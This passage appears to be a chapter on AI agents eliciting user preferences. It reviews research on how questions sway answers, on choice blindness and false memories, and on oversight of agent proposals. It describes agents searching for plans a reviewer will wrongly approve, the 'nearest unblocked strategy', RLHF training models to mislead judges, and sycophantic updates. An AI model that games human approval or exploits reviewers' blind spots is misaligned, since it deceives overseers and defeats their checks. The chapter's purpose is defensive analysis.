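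Asking "Is that all you want?" would not work, because users leave out whatever they take for granted. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, the user would never think to specify that the tea must contain water, but she could say whether she would mind tea without it.

They tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, creating false beliefs by deleting some conditions and effects from the robot's model of the task. In 13 problems, the robot found a plan that achieved everything in the expected outcome, so it asked no questions. In the others, it still asked fewer questions on average than a robot that asked about every part of that outcome, though sometimes only slightly fewer. No people took part, and the simulated answers were always correct.

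The method also assumes that the robot already knows what the user believes about it, which is a strong assumption because those beliefs caused the problem. A simpler precaution for the folder agent is to ask about results instead of actions. For example, it could ask, "Merging these folders will replace 11 older files. Is that all right?" This question corrects the manager's mistake even if the agent never discovers it.

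### How often people agree

The response model requires a value for the scaled difference between options, and one way to estimate it is to measure how often people agree. In 2022, OpenAI reported that the people who compared answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed about 73 per cent of the time. In 2025, experienced professionals who compared pieces of work for GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on realistic professional tasks, agreed about 71 per cent of the time, so more expertise and newer AI systems had not made agreement much more common.

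If two people make independent mistakes and each picks the better option with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 73 per cent gives p = 0.84, which corresponds to a scaled difference of about 1.7. Typical comparisons would then fall between the 55 per cent and 95 per cent cases. The agreement rate is an average, so the questions could be a mixture of very easy and nearly impossible ones.

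Some 2026 studies used questions with known correct answers. Participants in the study by Tulli and colleagues failed to give the best answer nearly a third of the time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people judged 68.3 per cent of requests correctly with the short description and 80.8 per cent with the prompt that showed consequences. These rates come from different tasks, but they suggest that an agent should not treat a single answer as almost certainly correct without evidence that people answer that kind of question reliably.

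The rate at which people agree doesn't show whether their disagreements come from mistakes or from different preferences. An agreement rate of 73 per cent would also result if nobody made mistakes but 84 per cent of people preferred one kind of answer and 16 per cent preferred the other. A system that treated the 16 per cent as careless would learn to ignore them. For an agent with a single user, it is more useful to know whether she gives the same answer when asked again after forgetting her first one.

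### Why repetition removes noise but not bias

Noise is error that varies unpredictably from one answer to the next, while bias is error in the same direction each time. Averaging several answers reduces noise but not bias.

Suppose each person answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of them are:

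3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If people each answer 20 per cent of questions wrongly and their errors are independent, a majority vote among three of them is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and a vote among five about 6 per cent. But if the word "archive" misleads them all on the same fifth of the questions, the majority will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, however many people vote.

Most real cases probably involve both shared and independent errors. If everyone gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, and each person also makes independent mistakes on 11 per cent of the rest, the individual error rate is again about 20 per cent. Taking the majority answer of three people reduces it to about 13 per cent, but asking more people can't bring it below 10 per cent.

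| Cause of a 20% error rate | Majority of three | Very large majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent mistakes | 10% | almost 0% |
| Half shared, half independent | 13% | 10% |
| Shared mistakes | 20% | 20% |

A learning system that treats bias as noise will also become overconfident. Suppose the system starts out 50 per cent sure that the right answer is yes, and assumes that each answer it gets is wrong one time in five. After three people say yes, it will be 98 per cent sure. If all three were repeating the same mistaken assumption, their answers should count as only one, and the system should be 80 per cent sure.

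The standard response model assumes that errors are random. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites earlier research showing that a learner that makes this assumption can go badly wrong when people repeat the same mistake. If the manager puts off archiving every week, the agent may conclude that she dislikes archives, when she actually keeps underestimating how soon she will need the space.

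### Preferences that form during the question

Even well-informed, careful people can give unreliable answers. In experiments that began around 1970, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a lower chance of a larger win. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. An agent would therefore infer opposite preferences from these people depending on whether it asked them to choose a bet or to price each one.

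Such research led psychologists to argue that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, instead of recalling one they already hold. The form of the question affects what they consider. Asking people to price a bet, for instance, draws attention to the amount they could win, while asking them to choose between bets may draw more attention to the odds.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while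 the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first programme.

On the usual reading, the two groups faced the same choice. Under the response model, the average scaled difference in favour of the certain outcome was about +0.9 in the first group and −1.3 in the second. No fixed reward function can produce both numbers, so a system would have to model how the wording affects the answer.

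Some of this effect may come from an unclear question. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the first programme sound better than the experimenters intended. If so, clearer wording would help, but it would not remove every influence of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and another in which people described their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

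The agent could test whether the manager's preference is settled by asking about it in two ways. It might ask her now whether to delete 212 of the 3,000 files, and later whether to keep only the other 2,788. If her answers conflict, neither is a safe basis for an irreversible action, so the agent could archive the files instead. Asking twice takes more of her time, and it can't detect a bias that affects both wordings. The first question may also give her a lasting opinion she didn't have before.

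### What behaviour cannot reveal

An agent could try to avoid all these problems by inferring the user's reward function from her behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. But to infer her wishes from her choices, the agent also has to know how good she is at getting what she wants.

The response model already has this problem, because we can infer only the product of β and the difference in value from behaviour. If the manager chooses one layout 55 per cent of the time, she may hardly care which she gets, or she may care a great deal and choose carelessly. Reversing the signs of both β and the reward function also leaves every probability unchanged, so her choices fit someone who usually picks what she hates as well as someone who usually picks what she likes.

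Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this result. They model a person as having a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her skills, habits and biases. Even if an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because some planner would turn it into those actions.

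Suppose the manager deletes files every Friday and spends Monday morning recovering some of them. The obvious explanation is that she wants a tidy folder and is bad at predicting which files she will need. But her behaviour fits several others:

- She wants nothing at all and acts purely from habit.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, including the recovery on Monday.
- She wants the opposite of what she does and always fails to get it.

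Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that describes a person's planner and reward function can also generate her behaviour. A few more instructions can then add that she wants nothing, or that her behaviour is exactly what she wants, so these absurd explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest possible one. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

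An earlier result shows that if any reward function is possible, then for every policy the agent might follow, there is at least one reward function under which its loss compared with the best policy is at least half of the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer than the absurd ones. A full account of her biases would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. They noted that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational.

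This part of the argument is weaker. A sensible explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if human minds work roughly as it describes. Similar reasoning would count against physics, since one could describe the history of the universe as a list of events with no laws, yet physicists still expect to find the laws. But the problem of reversal remains, because even if the sensible explanation is among the shortest, simplicity gives the agent little reason to prefer it to the opposite one.

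The usual reply is that a learning system can start with some assumptions about people. Assuming that β is positive, meaning that people choose what they prefer more often than what they don't, rules out the reversed explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't establish them. They hoped that a few modest ones would let a system infer the rest from enough data. They also pointed out that people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

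Later work shows that what a system can learn about people's preferences depends on how the designer assumes they behave. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) finds that, for people who give extra weight to immediate rewards, the assumed model of behaviour affects how ambiguous the reward function remains. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning what works. If an observer assumes only that her choices approach the best ones over time, it can recover her preferred action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how she ranks the others. If it instead assumes that her errors follow the standard response model, it can estimate the whole reward function, with an accuracy that depends on how often she visits each situation.

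Errors are useful in the second case because they show how strongly she prefers one option to another. If she chooses an option over its alternative 55 per cent of the time, her preference is probably weaker than if she chose it 95 per cent of the time. But this inference works only if her errors follow the assumed pattern, which would require her to know exactly how good each option is. People rarely know this, so the assumption is unrealistic.

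The agent still needs such assumptions when it asks questions, because answering is also behaviour. When the manager says, "I'd hate to lose those recordings," the agent has to assume she is sincere and understands the question. That is more plausible than assuming everything she does on a Friday afternoon reflects what she wants. But the agent still can't treat her opinion of her own mistakes as final, since her opinion may also depend on how and when it asks.

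## How being asked changes the user

The wording of a question can sway a single answer, as the disease experiment showed, but being asked can also change the user in ways that outlast the answer. If the agent asks the manager whether she expects to clear out the old drafts this month, she may become more likely to do it. If the agent wrongly describes the drafts as finished, she may later remember them that way. Once she has said yes to clearing them out, she may come to like the idea of a smaller folder because she sees it as her own choice. After answering a few sensible questions, she may check the agent's work less carefully.

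These are changes in behaviour, memory, preference and scrutiny, and the agent can cause any of them without trying to influence her. They are a problem for a system that learns from its user, because the calculations so far assume that her reward function stays the same while the agent learns about it. If the agent's question prompted the manager to delete her drafts, the deletion is weaker evidence of what she wanted beforehand than the agent will assume.

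### Asking about an action can change whether people do it

Psychologists call the effect of questions on later behaviour the question-behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, cite an experiment in which asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 per cent.

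Most results are less striking. Wood and colleagues combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who do something from half to about 60 per cent. The effect was larger in laboratories than in everyday settings, larger among students than among other people, and smaller when more time had passed since the question. It was also larger for easy and socially approved actions, which would include tidying a folder. Questions about risky or undesirable behaviour had no reliable effect.

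Publication bias probably inflates these figures, because small studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't. When Wood and colleagues adjusted for 18 studies that seemed to be missing, the average effect fell to 0.15. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, reviewed 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an average effect of only 0.06. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who perform a behaviour from 50 per cent to between 52 and 53 per cent.

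In six of those trials, the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. The average effect in these six was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.09 in the other 37. Miles and colleagues still think the effect is real but small, partly because it also appeared in the trials with the soundest methods overall. The six registered trials also differed a lot from one another. An effect of this size hardly matters for a single user. But if it is real, a company whose assistant asks a million people the same question could change what more than 20,000 of them do.

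Nobody has established why the effect occurs. One explanation is that the question brings an existing attitude to mind, so the person is more likely to act on it. Another is that it reminds her that she hasn't done what she thinks she should, and she acts to relieve the discomfort. A third is that she imagines the action in order to answer, which makes it seem easier or more likely. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these. Their measure of how readily attitudes came to mind explained almost none of the variation between studies, and their ratings of discomfort explained very little. Questions that should have made the action easier to imagine were associated with smaller effects, the opposite of what the third explanation predicts. The tests were indirect, though, because independent raters estimated what the original participants had probably felt.

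### Questions that alter memories

In 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students asked about cars that "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average, while those asked about cars that "contacted" each other estimated 31.8. To test whether the verb also changed what students remembered, Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment with 150 students. They asked one group about speed using "smashed into" and another using "hit", while a third group was not asked about speed. A week later, they asked all three groups whether there had been any broken glass. The film showed none, but 32 per cent of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14 per cent of the "hit" group and 12 per cent of the third.

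Loftus later helped test whether chatbots can have a similar effect. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the shop where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The table shows the average number of the five false details that people accepted in the memory test.

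| Before the memory test | Straight away | One week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Chan and colleagues instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with each answer and reinforce it, so it told people who confirmed the false detail that they were correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. The written survey therefore better shows the effect of misleading questions alone. It roughly doubled the number of false memories at first and still added about nine percentage points after a week. The scripted chatbot's results did not reliably differ from the survey's, so there is no clear sign that people are more suggestible just because a chatbot is asking.

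An agent could plant a false memory by accident. Suppose it wrongly infers that someone has transcribed the interview recordings and asks the manager, "Where should I put the recordings your colleague has transcribed?" She names a folder and later remembers that the transcripts exist. If the agent then asks her whether it can safely delete the recordings, her yes will look like independent confirmation of its guess, even though she got the idea from the agent's question. The agent could avoid this by first asking whether anyone has transcribed the recordings.

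### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The researchers then used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, and asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

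A swap can also affect what people choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had 40 people choose between pairs of faces and swapped three of each person's choices. When the participants saw the pairs again, they repeated their original choice 93.3 per cent of the time if there had been no swap, but 56.6 per cent if there had. When they had not noticed the swap, the figure was 43.8 per cent, so they more often picked the face they had originally turned down.

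The effect extends to political opinions, which people might be expected to know better. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people to rate 12 political statements on a tablet, which secretly moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. Going over their answers with a researcher, participants corrected only half of the altered ones. Their views shifted towards the false answers and were still shifted a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had to explain the answers than among those who only had to confirm them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. However, Strandberg and colleagues note that a 2014 experiment with faces, by Taya and colleagues, found a shift at first but none after a week.

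A software agent can do the same thing by accident if it records an answer wrongly. Suppose the manager says she wants to keep old drafts, but the agent records the opposite. A month later it tells her, "You prefer to delete old drafts. Could you say why?" She may come up with a reason, and giving it may help to persuade her. She may also misremember her original answer. In an experiment described in *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants who had accepted an altered answer later remembered their answer as closer to the altered version 68 per cent of the time. They misremembered only 19 per cent of unaltered answers. The agent could reduce the risk by quoting her original words before asking her to explain them.

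People who supply training data for language models are no better at noticing swaps. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to compare pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per worker, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the one the worker had chosen. The workers failed to report 91 per cent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One worker chose an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after a swap, praised the other response as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet.

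The result suggests that a company shouldn't count on annotators to catch errors in how its software records their choices. It doesn't mean that 91 per cent of training labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation software does not swap people's answers. The workers were also judging unfamiliar text, and the explanation page did not show the other response for comparison. Wu did not test whether the workers' later preferences changed, and relied on the earlier experiments for that claim.

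Replacing the annotators with language models would create a different problem. Wu tested 15 models, and nine almost always objected when told calmly that they had chosen the response they had rejected. When explicitly pressed to change its choice, however, the typical model did so about 91 per cent of the time.

### Less checking after clarifying questions

Approval fatigue sets in after many requests, but even two useful questions may make a user less careful about what comes next.

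In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used a simulated assistant to make three everyday decisions. The six scenarios were buying earbuds, buying a smart lock, buying a car, renting an apartment, visiting New York and arranging a group dinner. Half the participants received a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

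Each scenario had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference that the scenario left open. In one part, the smart lock had to be in place within a week, but the participant could install it herself or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about two of the three preferences and followed the answers in its recommendation.

Each participant received one correct recommendation and two that each broke one requirement. For example, the assistant might suggest a lock that the participant could install herself, as she had asked, but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot a mistake by checking the recommendation against the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

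| | No questions | After two questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed recommendations in which people named the flaw | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically reliable, so the experiment doesn't establish that people found fewer flaws overall. They became more willing to accept both good and bad recommendations, by a similar amount. This saves the user time when the recommendation is correct.

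However, people who had answered questions were more likely to accept a flawed recommendation if the flaw was in a part the questions had covered (60 per cent) than if it was in the other part (43 per cent). They were also less likely to name the flaw (23 per cent against 37). People who had answered no questions accepted 39 per cent of flawed recommendations, close to the 43 per cent, so most of the extra acceptance involved topics the assistant had asked about.

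Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes the topic feel settled. In ordinary conversation, a question, an answer and an acknowledgement usually show that two people have understood each other. But in the smart lock example, the exchange settles who will install the lock, not when it will arrive. Participants who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their requirements better and reported less need to double-check its plans, although they did not report more trust in it generally.

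The experiment can't show that asking alone caused the difference, because the questions also made the recommendations fit better. The assistant followed the preferences of people who had answered and chose options at random for everyone else. People had less reason to want changes when the recommendation suited them, and requests for a different option on grounds of taste fell from 19 to 11 per cent of cases. Researchers could separate the two causes by collecting everyone's preferences a week earlier and using them in every recommendation, then questioning only half of the participants again just before the recommendation.

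The decisions also had no consequences for the participants, who might check more carefully before spending their own money. But the researchers had chosen a kind of mistake that people could find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error.

Zheng and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that the assistant run extra checks on the parts of its work that draw on the user's answers. If the manager tells the assistant to arrange the folder by client, it should check that the new arrangement doesn't break the monthly report, because she may assume that her answer covered everything about the layout.

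### Discovery or distortion

A question can also change someone's mind for the better. The manager may never have thought about old drafts until the agent asks, and then realise she needs them for her annual review. On this view, questions help people discover what they want, and a system that avoided influencing them at all would be less helpful.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had language models interview people about what they wanted in tasks such as recommending articles. The answers were often more informative than instructions the participants had written or examples they had labelled, and participants said the interviews raised considerations they had not anticipated. Zheng and colleagues cite research on web search in which good clarifying questions helped people decide what to compare and explore a topic in more depth,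 while poor questions made their searches worse.

We can't tell from a person's own report whether a question helped her discover a preference or gave her a new one. Leading questions, like helpful ones, raise new considerations, and people who defend an option that was secretly swapped for the one they chose seem to believe they are describing their own taste.

Psychologists have had a similar difficulty testing whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate several paintings, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen painting's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's tends to fall. Chen and Risen repeated this with a second group who gave both sets of ratings before choosing. As Johansson and colleagues explain, this group's ratings moved apart in the same way, although the choice came too late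 to have caused the change. A single rating is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, so the second rating and the choice may both reflect a preference that the first rating missed.

Experiments can avoid this problem by ensuring that people's existing preferences do not determine what they appear to choose. The card trick does this, as does an experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, in which people made what was really an arbitrary choice before they could see the options. They later rated the chosen option more highly if they believed they had chosen it themselves, but not if they believed a computer had. So choosing can apparently change a preference as well as reveal one, and an agent that asks for many comparisons may create some of the preferences it records.

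To find out which is happening with an agent's questions, researchers could randomly assign people different questions. Suppose half of managers would prefer to arrange their folders by client if nobody asked them anything. One group is asked how they look for a client's files, and another how they look for last year's files. If 70 per cent of both groups then prefer arranging by client, the questions may have helped them notice something about their work. If the figures are 80 per cent and 40 per cent, at least four in ten managers would have ended up with a different preference if they had been asked the other question.

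Agreement between the groups would not be enough, since both questions might push people the same way. The researchers would also need to check whether the new preferences serve people well later. They could assign layouts at random, regardless of what the managers had said, and return a month later to measure how quickly each manager finds her files and ask whether she wants to switch. If the questions helped managers discover what they wanted, preferences stated after them should predict these results better than preferences stated without them. Without random assignment, managers who got the layout they asked for might like it simply because they thought they had chosen it.

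This test works best if the manager has stable needs that a question could uncover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of the answers used to train AI systems come from people who had no real opinion or made one up on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the study's data changed the majority view of what was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

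If the manager had no opinion about old drafts before the agent asked, the question may have determined which opinion she formed, though it could not have distorted an existing one. In that case, the agent should treat her answer as a new and possibly temporary opinion.

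## Searching for proposals the user will wrongly approve

An agent can get approval for a bad plan even if every question it asks is honest and the manager's wishes never change. Suppose she refuses to let it delete some old drafts. The agent still has to shrink the folder, so it proposes a slightly different plan, describes it accurately and gets another refusal. If it keeps proposing plans, she may eventually approve one only because she misjudged it.

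### The arithmetic of asking again

Suppose the manager wrongly approves 1 per cent of bad plans, and her mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of n bad plans gets through is

1 − 0.99^n

That is 1 per cent for a single plan, about 10 per cent for ten plans and 63 per cent for 100. These figures hold only if she checks the hundredth plan as carefully as the first, and approval fatigue would raise the risk.

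If some of the proposals are good, the chance that an approved one is bad depends on the mix of good and bad proposals. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by a fixed factor, the share of good plans the reviewer approves divided by the share of bad ones. If the manager approves 90 per cent of good plans and 1 per cent of bad ones, the factor is 90. Only about 1 per cent of the plans she approves will be bad if half of the agent's plans are good, but 92 per cent will be bad if one plan in a thousand is good.

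An agent that keeps submitting plans until one is approved moves towards the second situation. Suppose half its tasks are easy, and half the plans it makes for those are good, while the other tasks have no good solution. If the agent submits one plan per task, about 3 per cent of the plans she approves are bad. If it submits up to 100 per task and stops at the first yes, 39 per cent are bad, because she now approves a bad plan for most of the impossible tasks.

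*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in programming. A standard set of tests served as the reviewer, and a longer set showed which accepted programs were wrong. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later acceptances came increasingly from hard problems, where a wrong program was more likely to pass. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that, however many attempts the system made, some solutions passed an automatic check but failed a manual one.

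### When the reviewer's mistakes are related

The 63 per cent figure depends on the mistakes being independent. If all 100 plans are versions of one idea, the manager will probably judge them alike.

| The manager's mistakes | Chance that at least one of 100 bad plans passes |
| --- | --- |
| Independent, 1% each | 63% |
| Same verdict within each of ten groups of ten plans | 10% |
| Same verdict on all 100 plans | 1% |
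| Independent, but the search favours plans that she misses 5% of the time | 99% |
| The search has found a kind of plan that she always misses | 100% |

Related mistakes protect the user from an agent that tries variations of a bad plan without knowing which she will approve. But they also give her blind spots, which are kinds of bad plan she approves every time. An agent that has learned about one of these, from her past answers or from training, needs only one proposal to get a bad plan approved.

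A test on randomly chosen bad plans might therefore correctly put the manager's error rate at 1 per cent, yet be a poor guide to her error rate on the plans an agent submits. To measure that rate, someone would have to independently judge a sample of the agent's approved plans.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Refusals can lead an agent to a bad plan that the manager will approve, even if the agent knows nothing about her. Suppose there are 100 bad plans for the folder and she would recognise 99 of them as bad. Each refusal removes one from the agent's list, so after 99 refusals the only bad plan left is the one she will approve.

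Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this danger with an AI that has the goal of making people happy. It starts by telling jokes and organising files, but as it becomes more capable it considers giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, and it starts to research an unlisted one. After they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to pay people to do so. Each time, the AI switches to the plan most similar to its previous one that the new penalty doesn't cover.

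The article gives three conditions for this to happen. First, the system must be searching for whatever achieves a goal, so that a plan similar to the blocked one can score almost as well. Second, the range of possible actions must be too complicated for anyone to list all the close substitutes. But in a simple game like noughts and crosses, a designer could forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the system must lack a complete account of what people value, since otherwise it could reject the substitutes itself.

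In a comment on the article, Christiano agreed with most of this but doubted it would matter much. He thought a system that maximises an explicit goal, minus penalties for known bad solutions, was so clearly doomed that sensible people would not build one. Yudkowsky replied that systems guided by human approval would probably end up searching for a maximum too. In their longer exchange about predicting the user's answers, also on Arbital, Christiano had conceded that something might go wrong if plans were optimised to avoid being classed as objectionable, but he thought this should never happen. So their disagreement is partly about what developers will do.

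### Training on human approval

Developers already run a similar search when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. Even if the user later sees only one answer, training has already searched through many for the kind that people approve.

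Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for the quick checks people tend to make.

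They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The judges saw output from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
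| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The judges spent as much time on the trained models' output as before, or slightly more, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

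A re-examination published in December 2025 considerably weakened this seemingly strong evidence that ordinary training on approval makes errors persuasive. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage a question was about, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether it was true. The software also cut the passages so short that, in about 87 per cent of cases, the model being trained could not have worked out the answer either.

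Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. The newer model learned very little when they shortened the passages again, so access to the full passage accounted for most of the gain. They didn't repeat the human study, the programming experiment or the training with the task-specific reward. They report that Wen's team considered the missing information a realistic part of the design, because people judging answers often can't check a long text.

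The two results are compatible. Being right is a good way to earn approval from someone who can check the answer, but when they can't check it, training can reward only how convincing the answer sounds. The manager can't check when the agent asks her about interview recordings she has never heard, so the original result is still relevant to the hardest queries. However, we can no longer use it to estimate how large the effect is when developers train a model competently.

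Other recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond one faulty experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF more than 80 per cent of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, but in simulated sales conversations the model also made more unverified claims and used more vague or selectively true language. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which human preference data leads a model to drift towards agreement.

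Approvals of an agent's actions could have the same effect if developers train on them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that if a tired user's quick approvals count as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This is a prediction, which the paper describes as a potential feedback loop.

### Limiting resubmissions

The simplest precaution is to limit how many plans an agent may propose for a task. If the manager misses 1 per cent of bad plans, a limit of three reduces the chance that one gets through from 63 to 3 per cent. The agent will sometimes give up on a task that a fourth plan would have solved, but the limit can still be worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty of 4. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four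 models they compared. With larger penalties, it was sometimes zero.

Some agent software, including Claude Code's auto mode, has limits of this kind. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software around a model, recommends ending an agent's turn after several refusals but leaves open how many. *AC4A* (2026), by contrast, describes an access-control system with an optional mode in which the agent retries a denied action until the software grants the permission automatically. The paper says this mode provides no security beyond a log of what the agent did.

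A limit on requests also has to cover all the agents working on a task, because ten agents with three attempts each can send the manager 30 proposals. Even then, an agent can draft 100 plans, predict her response to each and submit only the one it predicts she is most likely to approve. That counts as one request, so the limit doesn't restrict the agent's search through the other plans, or any similar search that took place in training.

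### Drawing proposals from a trusted source

An agent could avoid most of this selection by drawing its plans from a source that doesn't depend on what the manager will approve. Suppose a model imitates how careful colleagues tidy folders, and 2 per cent of its plans are bad. If the manager wrongly approves 1 per cent of the bad plans, a plan drawn at random has a 0.02 per cent chance of being bad and getting through. If the agent instead draws 100 plans and submits the one she seems most likely to approve, the chance could rise a hundredfold, to about 2 per cent, because one such plan among the 100 is enough. This is still an upper bound, which an unrestricted search doesn't have.

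The stricter remedy on Arbital would limit the system to categories of action that people have explicitly permitted. Both approaches give up some useful plans that no colleague would have thought of. They still allow ordinary human mistakes, such as deleting "temp", which a careful colleague might well have done.

A better source can also make the remaining errors harder to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on programming problems with a fixed set of tests. The tests passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of the wrong programs from the much stronger GPT-4o. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a reviewer's error rate measured on one model may greatly underestimate the rate on its successor.

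### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers must both approve a plan, and each misses 1 per cent of bad plans. If their errors are independent, one bad plan in 10,000 gets past both, and the chance that at least one of 100 bad plans gets through is about 1 per cent. If the second reviewer misses half of the bad plans that the first one misses, that chance rises to 39 per cent.

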